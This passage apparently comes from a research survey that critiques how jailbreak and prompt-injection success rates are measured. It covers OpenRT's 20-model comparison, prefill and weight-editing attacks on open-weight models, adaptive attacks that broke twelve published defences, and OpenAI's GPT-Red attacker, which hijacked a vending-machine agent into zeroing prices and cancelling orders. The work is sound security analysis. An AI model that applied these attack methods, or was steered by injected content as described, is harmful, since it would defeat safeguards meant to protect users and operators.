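They conclude that different variants expose different weaknesses, so a developer who looks only at the best variant will miss some. But Union Coverage gives the attacker more attempts than the best ASR does (36 instead of one for bijection learning). The comparison of Generation Exploitation with GCG has the same mismatch. To show that the variety of settings matters, they would have to give the best variant the same number of attempts as all the variants combined.

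The PAIR results give some reason to doubt that successes are independent. With three rounds, the three sets of instructions succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of the goals on Mistral. If those successes had been independent, at least one set would have worked on about 93% of the goals. The actual figure was 88%, so the three sets tended to succeed on the same goals.

The VSM depends heavily on which variants a team includes. On all three targets, the best setting for bijection learning used a "cipher" that left all 26 letters unchanged, so the request wasn't disguised. Most other settings required a small model to decode a real cipher, and these settings mostly failed. Adding more of them would raise the VSM without changing the attack. The two figures are therefore most useful next to a full list of variants and their results. Publishing that list takes little extra work, since the team has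 already run the tests.

### What to report with an ASR

For readers to interpret an ASR or compare it with another, the paper needs to give:

- the goals, the definition of success, and the judge's error rates for that target and attack;
- whether the rate counts responses or goals, and whether one prompt had to work for every goal;
- the number of responses scored per goal and the rule for combining them, preferably with a curve from one attempt up to the full budget;
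- the target's settings, including its temperature and system prompt;
- the calls to the target, attacker model and judge, whether the attack stopped at its first success, and how the averages treat failed goals;
- the queries and goals used to develop the attack, and whether any of those goals appear in the final test;
- the number of runs and variants tried, the result of each, and how the team chose the one it reports;
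- the rate for plain requests, repeated as many times as the attack was allowed to try.

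## Reported rates on open-weight and commercial models

Several of the systems described so far succeed on nearly every goal against both open-weight and commercial models. But most studies choose their own attacks, judge and query budget, so their rates are weak evidence of how one model compares with another, or of whether keeping a model's parameters private protects it. In *OpenRT*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks against 20 models and used one judge throughout, which makes their rates a better basis for comparison.

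### Twenty models under the same attacks

OpenRT, a toolkit from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, contains 37 attacks, 35 of which need only a model's outputs. Ten of the 20 models tested faced all 35 of these attacks, nine of which use images, and the other ten faced only the 26 text-only attacks. The goals came from HarmBench's plain requests. Attacks that needed a model to write or plan prompts used DeepSeek-V3.2, which was also one of the targets. GPT-4o-mini graded the replies from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success.

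The next table gives each model's average ASR, calculated from the published results. The last column covers only the 26 text attacks, which were run on every model.

| Model | Weights | All attacks run | 26 text attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | closed | 13.4% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | closed | 22.9% | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | closed | 33.3% | 34.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | closed | 36.7% | 37.4% |
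| Qwen3-Max | closed | 37.6% | 37.6% |
| MiniMax-M2 | open | 39.0% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | open | 41.9% | 41.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | closed | 40.9% | 42.8% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | open | 43.4% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | open | 47.6% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | open | 49.2% | 49.2% |
| GLM-4.6 | open | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | closed | 54.1% | 55.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | open | 57.3% | 60.4% |
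| ERNIE 4.5 | open | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | open | 62.8% | 66.1% |
| Kimi K2 | open | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | closed | 64.8% | 67.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | open | 72.1% | 72.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | open | 72.5% | 72.5% |

On the text attacks, the average success rate is 39% for the eight closed models and 56% for the twelve open-weight models. Including the image attacks barely changes these averages (38% and 56%). Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the two groups are comparably susceptible and that keeping a model closed provides no tangible protection against sophisticated attacks. They point out that only GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged below 30%, but both are closed, and five closed models had lower average rates than every open-weight model.

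Their conclusion holds up better for the strongest attacks:

| Attack | GPT-5.2 | Eight closed models | Twelve open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoSynth | 99% | 97% | 100% |
| X-Teaming | 75.5% | 83% | 93% |
| PAIR | 38.5% | 61% | 85% |
| DeepInception | 15.5% | 30% | 64% |
| GPTFuzzer | 11% | 32% | 81% |
| AutoDAN | 2% | 16% | 39% |

EvoSynth breaks nearly every model, so its success rates don't distinguish open-weight models from commercial ones. The gap between the two groups is widest for GPTFuzzer, which evolves variants of jailbreak templates that people shared online in 2023. Perhaps the makers of commercial models have trained them harder against such templates, or filter them out. An attacker who reuses old jailbreaks would do much better against a typical open-weight model, but the kind of model would matter little to an attacker who can run EvoSynth.

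An average over attacks also depends on which attacks are in the collection, because models are vulnerable to different ones. DeepInception never worked on MiniMax-M2, but PAIR worked on it 90% of the time. Mousetrap, which hides the request in nested logic, succeeded on 97.5% of goals against GPT-5.2 and on none against Claude Haiku 4.5. MML, an image attack, had a success rate of 4.5% on GPT-5.2 and 75% on Haiku. A collection with more attacks like MML would have given Haiku a much higher average attack success rate.

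Even the 17-point gap between the groups may have little to do with whether the weights are public. The gap is smaller within Alibaba, whose closed Qwen3-Max averaged 37.6% and whose open-weight Qwen3-Next-80B and Qwen3-235B averaged 41.9% and 49.2%. Google's two closed models are 34 points apart. How much a developer invested in safety, and when, seems to matter at least as much as how it released the model. Isolating the effect of hosting would require attacking the same model with and without its maker's filters.

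### Doubtful entries in the common test

EvoSynth's ASR was 100% on 18 of the 20 models, 99% on GPT-5.2 and 74% on Claude Haiku 4.5. Seven of EvoSynth's eight authors also worked on OpenRT. They knew how to get the best results from their own attack but had to adapt most of the others from other teams' work. EvoSynth also rewrites its programs according to a judge's score, and Wang and colleagues name only one judge model, so the attack probably optimised against the same judge that graded it.

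AutoDAN-Turbo scored 0% on Llama 4 Scout, Kimi K2, Hunyuan-A13B and ERNIE 4.5, and 0.5% on DeepSeek-R1, although many simpler attacks succeeded on all five models. It scored 83.5% on Mistral Large 3, and other teams have reported averages of 62% and 77% across several models. Its extension, AutoDAN-Reasoning, reached 100% on DeepSeek-R1 in OpenRT. The low scores are more likely due to a fault in the implementation than to a weak attack.

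Rainbow Teaming's results in OpenRT also look suspicious. The method is designed to find varied attacks, but its successful prompts against GPT-5.2 had a diversity score below 0.001, which means they were virtually identical. There were probably very few of them, since the attack succeeded on only 0.5% of goals.

These faults hardly affect the comparison between the groups. Without AutoDAN-Turbo, for example, the averages on the text attacks are 40% and 58%. The faults matter more to anyone who uses OpenRT to show that a new attack beats the old ones.

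The tables also lack a row for plain requests, so they don't show how much each attack raised the success rate. The attacks had unequal budgets, too. Against GPT-5.2, GPTFuzzer made 9,705 model calls and used 9.4 million tokens to reach its 11% success rate, while some of the template attacks used fewer than 200,000 tokens.

### AgenticRed against commercial models

AgenticRed's searches ran only against small open-weight models, but Yuan and colleagues also tried the systems designed for Llama-2-7B or Qwen3-8B on larger models, without retuning. For comparison, they copied the results of other attacks from OpenRT. The next table adds OpenRT's figures for EvoSynth, which their comparison leaves out.

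| Model | AgenticRed | X-Teaming | EvoSynth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 95.5% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 75.5% | 99% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48% | 47.5% | 74% |
| Qwen3-Max | 96% | 94% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 99% | 100% |

AgenticRed also reached 100% on the older GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o. On Claude Sonnet 3.5 it reached 60%, below the 67.9% listed for X-Teaming. Yuan and colleagues credit all the comparison figures to OpenRT, but OpenRT's results don't include these three models, so some of the figures must come from elsewhere.

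For Claude Haiku 4.5, their table gives 48% and their text gives 44%. Which figure is correct determines whether AgenticRed or X-Teaming scored higher on that model. However, AgenticRed's main judge was the HarmBench classifier and OpenRT's was GPT-4o-mini, so even a ten-point lead could come from the difference in judges.

The paper calls all of these models proprietary, including DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, whose weights anyone can download. Those two are among the abstract's three examples of a 100% ASR on "the latest proprietary models". Without the DeepSeek models, AgenticRed's average ASR is about 85% across seven closed models, which is still striking for systems designed against models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

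AgenticRed's transfer to new targets is less surprising because it carries over a program, which can keep querying the new target and the judge until something works. Fixed prompts do much worse. AutoRISE's fixed prompts worked at most 8.5% of the time on GPT-5.2, and Gautam and colleagues got only 12.2% with them on GPT-5.4, even though AutoRISE had attacked that model during development.

AutoRISE's results also show that whether a model is open or closed poorly predicts its vulnerability. The prompts it developed against moderately robust models worked 91% of the time on DeepSeek-V3.2, which is open-weight, and 87% on GPT-4.1 and 86% on Grok 3, which are closed. It had attacked all three during development. The prompts worked 23% of the time on Kimi-K2.5, an open-weight model it had not attacked.

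### What an attacker can do with the weights

OpenRT treats every model as a black box. This suits the closed models but makes the open-weight ones look safer than they are, because someone who downloads a model can also attack it in ways that prompting doesn't allow.

In one attack, called prefilling, the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply and lets the model continue. The research nonprofit FAR.AI published the largest study of prefilling, *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026), in February 2026. The study tested 50 models from six developers on ClearHarm's 179 dangerous requests, using 23 kinds of opening in five versions each, or 115 attempts per request. An attempt counted as successful only if two automated judges both rated the reply as strongly helpful.

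With all 115 attempts, the ASR approached 100% for nearly every model. The version of Qwen3-Next that reasons before answering was the most resistant of the large recent models, but its ASR was still 75%. The best single kind of opening succeeded on 74% of requests for GLM-4.7 and on more than 90% for DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones from the same family.

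Struppek and colleagues gave plain requests the same 115 attempts as prefilled ones, so the number of tries doesn't distort the comparison. Most of the large recent models resisted plain requests fairly well, but DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of them. Prefilling therefore added little to what a user could already get from that model by repeating a plain request, but it added a great deal for the others.

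A low rate could also rise sharply when the attack suited the model. The standard version of the attack had an ASR of 25% on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. A different version raised this to at least 99%, although the model then did much worse on maths problems. An opening written for that model reached 92.2% and lowered its maths score by only about five points. On the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next, tailored attacks reached 54.8% and 83.8%, compared with 32.4% for the best general one.

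OpenRT includes an attack also called Prefill, but it works through the prompt alone. It succeeded on 0.5% of goals against Qwen3-Next-80B and 4% against GLM-4.6. The requests, judges and number of attempts all differed from FAR.AI's, so the contrast between the results is only suggestive. Still, evaluators can't rely on a black-box test to detect this weakness.

Someone with the weights can also edit them so that the model stops refusing. Struppek and colleagues tested such edited versions of three models with five attempts per request and no prefilling. The ASRs were 98.3% for GPT-OSS-120B, 91.6% for the standard Qwen3-Next and 78.2% for its reasoning version. When GPT-5.2 compared the answers, it usually picked those from the edited Qwen3-Next models over those obtained by prefilling, but for GPT-OSS-120B it picked the prefilled answers 87% of the time.

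These results are for general questions that need little reasoning, and nobody checked whether the answers were correct. But researchers already rely on models that no longer refuse. *AI Security Leaderboard*, also from FAR.AI, used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write the harmful requests for its tests. The prefill study used a publicly available version of Google's Gemma 3 with its refusals already removed.

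### What the maker of a hosted model can do

A company that hosts its own model can add filters to the safeguards built into the model. *AI Security Leaderboard* recommends screening the user's input, the model's reasoning and its output separately, so that an attack that gets past one filter may still fail at another. Someone who runs an open-weight model can leave these filters out. With a hosted model, an outsider often can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the attack.

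Filters also block legitimate work. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) measures how well models can break encryption schemes, and the safeguards on GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 blocked its tests. The researchers could test Claude Mythos 5 only because they were working with people at Anthropic. Nothing blocked the tests on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. GLM-5.2 broke 65.3% of the schemes in the benchmark's first tier, and Mythos 5 broke 85.7%. On the full-strength schemes in the harder second tier, the rates were 4.4% and 8.9%. A criminal blocked by the hosted models could also have used GLM-5.2, though it is weaker than Mythos 5.

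Hiding a model's reasoning can also help defend against attacks. Struppek and colleagues found that when an attack succeeded on several open-weight reasoning models, the model typically wrote the harmful instructions in its reasoning, then refused in its final answer. They counted this as a success because the harmful content was usually well organised, often as step-by-step instructions or executable code. If a company had shown users only the final answer, they would have seen just the refusal.

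A company can hinder searches that need many queries by suspending suspicious accounts. It can also change the model after a test. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that by 5 June 2026 a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash was giving shorter, less detailed harmful answers than before. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first model that doesn't let users switch reasoning off. The researchers had told Anthropic that making reasoning compulsory was the easiest way to stop their attack, but they don't know whether this influenced the decision.

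Such changes protect users but make published rates hard to check. Anyone can still download Llama 2 and repeat an experiment from 2023, but a rate for a hosted model applies only to the service as it was when tested. A later team that gets a lower rate may be testing a different system under the same name. Gautam and colleagues warn of the same problem with their three judges, which are commercial models whose behaviour may shift between versions.

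A company can withdraw a hosted model in an emergency, but neither companies nor governments can recall a model that people have already downloaded. On 12 June 2026, three days after Claude Fable 5 came out, the US Commerce Department suspended access to it and to Mythos 5 because of a jailbreak. According to F5 (2026), a security company, Amazon researchers had used the technique to get Fable 5 to identify a few known software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. The order covered all foreign nationals, whom Anthropic couldn't reliably identify, so both models went offline for everyone. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that Fable 5 returned on 1 July with the jailbreak addressed.

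### Models from the second half of 2026

The most informative independent test of newer commercial models is FAR.AI's, from June and July 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* combines 67 building blocks, most adapted from public sources, into 1,000 random jailbreaks and 500 chosen by an experienced red teamer. A jailbreak counts as universal if it works on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five fields: chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological, explosive, and cyber threats. The costs below are estimates for an attacker who tries random combinations. The lower bounds come from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

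| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 expert ones | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

Hosting a model gives the company an opportunity to add safeguards but evidently doesn't guarantee good ones, since all four of these models are closed. F5 found the same extremes in its own tests, with Claude Fable 5 entering the security ranking in *AI Insights August 2026* (2026) at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom.

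The zeros don't rule out a large number of working jailbreaks. If none of 1,000 random jailbreaks works, up to about 0.3% of all possible ones could still work, at 95% confidence. The building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, so that could be 300,000 or more. The test also wouldn't have counted a jailbreak that worked on 70% of the requests in every field.

The automated judge also missed 23.6% of the successes that people found in a check of 600 responses. If it missed that share of every jailbreak's successes, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to pass the 75% mark. In biology the judge missed 33%, so even a perfect jailbreak would score about 67% on average. That may help explain why the expert's jailbreaks produced no universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in biology, but 10 for the earlier Grok 4.3. The judge can't always be that strict, though, because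 many jailbreaks passed the mark for Grok in other fields.

More importantly, the test leaves out every attack that adapts to the target's replies, including PAIR, AgenticRed, EvoSynth and the other searches with the highest reported rates. FAR.AI's test found no universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.5 either, yet DARWIN achieved 93.7% of its goals against the same model with up to 60 queries each. Both results can be right, because DARWIN used ordinary benchmark requests and needed only one success per goal, while FAR.AI looked for a single fixed attack that would work on most requests about weapons or hacking, topics that companies probably guard more closely.

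*For Research Purpose Only* (November 2026) reports a rare result for an attack on GPT-5.6 Sol, using 50 AdvBench requests and two judges, GPT-4 and Llama Guard. Four existing attacks had a 0% success rate under both judges. One version of the paper's own attack, JARC, succeeded on 38% of requests according to GPT-4 and 36% according to Llama Guard. The other version's rates were 8% and 50%, so the judges disagreed about at least 21 of the 50 replies. JARC had done considerably better in May on the frontier models of the time.

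*JailMeter* (2026), which scored 11 attacks on twelve Llama and GPT models, also found that success rates generally fell for newer models. In its tests, small models sometimes resisted attacks better than large ones simply because they couldn't follow complicated instructions. A more capable successor could lose that protection.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, an undated talk, Xander Davies describes a similar trend for closed models. He says his team at the UK AI Security Institute, which tests safeguards for the major companies, has found jailbreaks in every frontier model it tested, but that finding them takes far more work than it used to. Safeguards can therefore improve a great deal while every model remains vulnerable.

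The most recent broad test of open-weight models is MLCommons' October 2026 benchmark, in which attacks raised the share of unsafe responses only from 11% to 19%. Maple and colleagues report an average rise of about 21 percentage points for the three models with 31 billion parameters or fewer, which implies that the average for the other five hardly changed. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to plain requests.

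These results don't show that the larger models are robust, because the benchmark uses eleven known attacks, each in a single message, with no search. Maple and colleagues suggest that a model may have failed to parse a disguised request, or refused because the prompt was written in the style of a jailbreak, regardless of its content. The judges also tended to mark safe responses as unsafe, which could have raised the baseline. The attacks changed only the prompt, so the results don't cover prefilling or edited weights.

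The headline studies are older than most of these tests. OpenRT appeared in January 2026, and the newest commercial model that either OpenRT or AgenticRed attacked was GPT-5.2. Neither covers Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5, and their newest DeepSeek model is V3.2 rather than V4-Pro. Neither the headline studies nor the later independent tests cover the strongest public models as of December 2026: Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Nobody has yet published an ASR for AgenticRed or EvoSynth against any of them.

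## Why low reported rates rise when the attack is tuned to the defence

Many of the lowest success rates come from tests that use the same prepared attacks however the target responds. For example, Damianakis and Psounis tried AgentDojo's standard injection once in each scenario, and it hijacked Qwen3.6-35B in 10.4% of them. When an attacker model could also rewrite the injection up to 600 times, the rate rose to 68.2%. Claude Haiku 5.5's rate, measured on a sample of the same scenarios, rose only from 4.1% to 6.2%. The gap between the two models therefore grew from about six percentage points to 62 under the adaptive attack.

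A low attack success rate under a fixed attack can mean that the target is robust or that the attack is weak. An adaptive evaluation is meant to distinguish these cases by letting the attacker respond to the defence.

### Twelve defences attacked again

The best-known evaluation of this kind is *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

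The team attacked each defence with the existing methods that seemed most promising against it, using gradients, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and human volunteers.

The evolutionary version uses MAP-Elites, the grid-based algorithm behind Rainbow Teaming. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites earlier attempts, and a critic model grades each result from 1 to 10, so the search can rank failed attempts by how close they came to succeeding. The search may query the defended system up to 800 times per scenario. The next table compares it with AgentDojo's standard injection on some of the systems tested. The medians cover only the scenarios where the search succeeded.

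| Target | Added defence | Standard injection | Search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | none | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | none | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| GPT-5 Mini | none | 0% | 75% | 58 |
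| GPT-5 Mini | Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |

Spotlighting marks some of the text in the prompt so the model can tell trusted instructions from outside data. PIGuard is a filter that looks for injections. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent still takes the same actions. Meta-SecAlign is the specially trained version of Llama that Claudini's optimisers also broke.

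The standard injection never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. Testing a new defence on that model with that injection would therefore have given an attack success rate of 0%, even if the defence did nothing.

Much of the increase came from letting the attack learn from its results. On Llama-3.3-70B protected by MELON, the search reached a 76% success rate without any information about how MELON works, and 95% with a full description of it. Against the filters, the attacker also received the filter's verdict and confidence score, which a real attacker might not see.

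Nasr and colleagues conclude that defences like Spotlighting, which only change the prompt, make a model no more robust than it is without them. That fits the Gemini results but is too strong for GPT-5 Mini, where Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate by 28 percentage points. With 80 scenarios per system, a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. But the search ran only once per scenario and usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so restarting it several times might have narrowed the gap.

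Some defences also lower the attack success rate partly by making the agent less useful. With PIGuard, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%. An agent that fails at most of its work gives an attacker fewer chances to misuse it, so an attack success rate needs to come with a measure of the agent's usefulness.

### People against the search

More than 500 people entered a competition with $20,000 in prizes to break some of the same systems. People and the search both attempted 29 combinations of scenario, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on each of them, while the search succeeded on 69%. The comparison favours the people because it pools everyone's attempts but gives the search a single run. Of the three participants who tried all 29, one succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

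The competition also shows how much a success rate depends on whether it counts submissions or challenges. In one challenge, with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. That is a large reduction if the concern is a casual attacker who tries once, but participants still found a working attack in every challenge.

### Defences that limit what the agent can do

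The twelve defences all rely on a model to resist or recognise malicious text. Nasr and colleagues left out designs such as CaMeL, in which the system plans the agent's actions before it reads any outside text. In most of their scenarios, an injection could not change such a plan, so the attack would fail. These designs suit only some tasks, because an agent often has to read outside text before it can decide what to do.

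There is some evidence that other system-level defences work. Damianakis and Psounis took injections that had worked on Qwen3.6-35B and replayed them with one of three such defences in place. The injections worked again 7.7% of the time with Progent, 2.6% with DRIFT and 8.3% with ROPE. The injections were fixed, so an attack tuned to the defences could do better. However, they also cite results from AutoDojo in which an adaptive attack succeeded less than 10% of the time against each of the three. The defences reduced the agent's success at ordinary tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points, a large loss for many applications.

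### Adapting or just trying again

An adaptive attacker usually gets more attempts as well as feedback, and either could raise the success rate. The benchmark *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, ICML 2026) kept the scenarios, attackers, defenders and scoring the same and changed only how many rounds counted. An attacker model gets up to 15 rounds in each of 21 scenarios. The attacker sees the defender's earlier responses, while the defender treats every message as new. The attack success rate was 0–1% when only the first round counted and 8.3–19.0% when all 15 did.

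Repetition alone could explain much of that increase. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 14% of the time, in the middle of the reported range. To isolate the effect of adapting, the benchmark would need to compare 15 adaptive rounds with 15 unrelated opening messages.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), by OpenAI researchers, compared two ways of using the same attacker model with equal numbers of calls to a target. In one, the attacker made independent attempts. In the other, it could read each result before writing the next attack. The second method succeeded more often, and its lead grew with the number of calls. The test involved getting a chat model to break its developer's instructions, so the size of the effect could differ for agents.

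A better attack can also succeed more often without extra attempts. On Qwen3.6-35B, the standard injection succeeded in 10.4% of scenarios with one attempt at each. Damianakis and Psounis report that Climbing the Hill, the attacker trained by reinforcement learning, succeeded in 42.6% on its first attempt. It had trained on other targets, so what it learned was not specific to this model.

Jain and colleagues also found that combining three attacker models uncovered up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone. Results varied by scenario too. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall rates, 8.3% and 11.1%, but in one scenario Opus failed 60% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 7%. The margins of error are wide (36–80% and 1–30%), and this gap probably overstates the real one because it is the most striking among 21 scenarios. Still, the models' rankings generally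 differed between scenarios, with agreement of 0.21 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical rankings), so a different choice of scenarios could easily change which model looks safest.

### An attacker trained by self-play

GPT-Red is OpenAI's internal attacker model. It started as a copy of GPT-5.5, and Wallace and colleagues trained it with about as much computation as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning stage of its recent production models. They call this the largest documented training run devoted to safety.

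In self-play, an attacker, GPT-Red, and a defender train against each other. Each round starts with an ordinary task for the defender, such as searching the web or editing code, and a harmful goal for GPT-Red, such as leaking a password. GPT-Red may change one piece of outside content that the defender will read. It can test drafts on the defender and revise them before submitting a final version. Automated checks reject attacks that change anything a real attacker couldn't control. GPT-Red earns a reward if the final attack achieves its goal, and the defender earns one if it resists the attack and completes the original task. The defender has to complete the task because it could otherwise win by refusing to do anything.

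When the team trained an attacker against a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks, much as RL-Hammer did. Training against many defenders worked better because the defenders had different weaknesses. In one experiment with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to tailor each attack to its target.

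OpenAI's announcement *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that its GPT-Red model succeeded on 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1 in a copy of a public prompt injection competition, compared with 13% for human red teamers. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier competition, in which people did better than an automated search, because that result pooled everybody's attempts, while the 13% is an average for human-written attacks. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human average when it wrote one attack without access to the target. GPT-Red could query the target, so the 71-point gap reflects its larger number of attempts as well as its skill. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider.

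GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office as a small business. It first tried its attack on a simulation, then sent it to the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order.

### How robust GPT-5.6 became

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and the success rates fell sharply. They vary a great deal with the test:

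| Test of GPT-5.6 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Human-written attacks from the public competition, replayed | 0% |
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | 0.05% |
| New GPT-Red attacks in the competition's scenarios | below 4% |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and kinds of task left out of training | 11% to nearly 50% |

The last row is the hardest test because the team trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. Scoring errors may explain some of the failures. Even so, someone who saw only the first row would think OpenAI had solved the problem.

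The rates for GPT-Red's new attacks are also averages over attempts, so they don't show how many scenarios would fall to a persistent attacker.

A more basic problem is that GPT-Red finished training before GPT-5.6 learned to resist its attacks. In the test with new attacks, GPT-Red could still revise its text after seeing GPT-5.6's responses, which made this a much harder test than replaying old prompts. But its general strategy came from training against earlier models. During self-play, the attacker's success rate dipped when a defender learned to resist a strategy and recovered when the attacker found another. The low rates for GPT-5.6 may partly reflect such a dip. Training GPT-Red further against GPT-5.6 and measuring the rate again would test this.

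### What developers report

Anthropic has published success rates for different products, numbers of attempts and safeguards. VentureBeat summarises the February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic gives the browser results for the older Opus 4.5:

| Model and setting | Attempts | Without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | 0% | – |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 1 | 17.8% | – |
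| Opus 4.6, computer use | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.5, web browser | 100 per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |

Opus 4.6 never failed in one setting, but in computer use a persistent attacker succeeded more often than not, even though the safeguards helped. A single attack success rate for the model would therefore be misleading.

The browser rates are far lower, but they count individual attempts. Each is based on roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so a rate of 1.4% means about 30 to 45 successes. If every environment received its full 100 attempts, there were about 22 to 32 environments. The successes could all have come from one environment, or every environment could have had at least one.

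Rates that count at least one success across several attempts are easier to interpret. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks from the security firm Gray Swan succeeded against the model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every scenario had been equally easy to break, the rate after 100 attempts would have been well above 63%, so some scenarios were evidently much harder to break than others.

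Reported rates were lower for later models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, citing Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (24 July 2026), reports that attacks on browser agents failed in all 129 scenarios. In a Gray Swan test that allowed 15 attempts, the success rate fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. This is progress on that test, but these rates aren't comparable with the 63% for Opus 4.5, which came from a different test with more attempts. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of a larger population, zero successful attacks would still be compatible with a true rate of about 2.3%.

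Some developers also test with fixed attacks. Damianakis and Psounis note that Anthropic and Google replay a set from the public competition in their own reports. They also quote Anthropic's warning, in the system card for the newer Claude Opus 5.5, that fixed datasets "can provide a false sense of security". In the same card, Anthropic reports that early versions of the model learned to recognise injections in tool output but became more likely to follow instructions hidden in text that a user had pasted in. A test limited to tool output would have recorded only the improvement.

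### Does a determined attacker overstate the risk?

One objection is that adaptive tests give the attacker unrealistic advantages, and Damianakis and Psounis accept this about their own work. Their attacker knows the user's exact task and gets hundreds of attempts, whereas a real attacker rarely knows how a company has set up its agent and risks discovery with each failed attempt. They say their rates don't estimate the risk in everyday use. GPT-Red often has even more information, since it has access to the defender's full record of actions and word probabilities.

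This is a good reason not to read an adaptive success rate as the chance that an ordinary user will suffer an attack. Most attackers are neither skilled nor patient, and Nasr and colleagues agree that filters are useful for blocking them. But the risk of discovery protects a system less if attackers can practise elsewhere. GPT-Red made its failed attempts on the vending machine in a simulation, so the real agent's operators would have had nothing to detect. An attacker can likewise practise on a downloaded model or through a personal account on the same service. Others can then copy a working attack without repeating the search.

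Records of actual use would give better evidence of everyday risk. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic investigated a researcher's claimed jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 and found that some of the outputs hadn't come from the model and the rest contained only general, already public information. Anthropic also reviewed recent usage more widely and found no sign that anyone had got around the safeguards to produce dangerous content. That review is more relevant to everyday risk than any benchmark, but Anthropic was reviewing its own product, outsiders can't repeat the review, and it can miss attacks that the company's monitoring doesn't detect.

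### Measuring cost instead

Another proposal is to report how much effort an attack takes. Suppose each attempt costs $0.10 and has an independent 2% chance of success. On average, a success takes 50 attempts and costs $5. A defence that lowers the chance to 0.2% raises the average cost to $50. That might deter someone who wants a free snack from a vending machine, but not someone who expects to steal $10,000.

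A defence can increase the number of queries an attack needs even when the success rate barely changes. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, the search broke nearly every scenario on both Llama-3.3-70B and Meta-SecAlign-70B, but the median number of queries rose from 14 on Llama to 37 on Meta-SecAlign. So Meta-SecAlign's training made attacks harder, though 37 queries is still very few. Spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the median only from 13 to 14.

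These medians exclude failures, so they understate the effort needed on robust targets. The median for GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting excludes the 53% of scenarios in which the search never succeeded.

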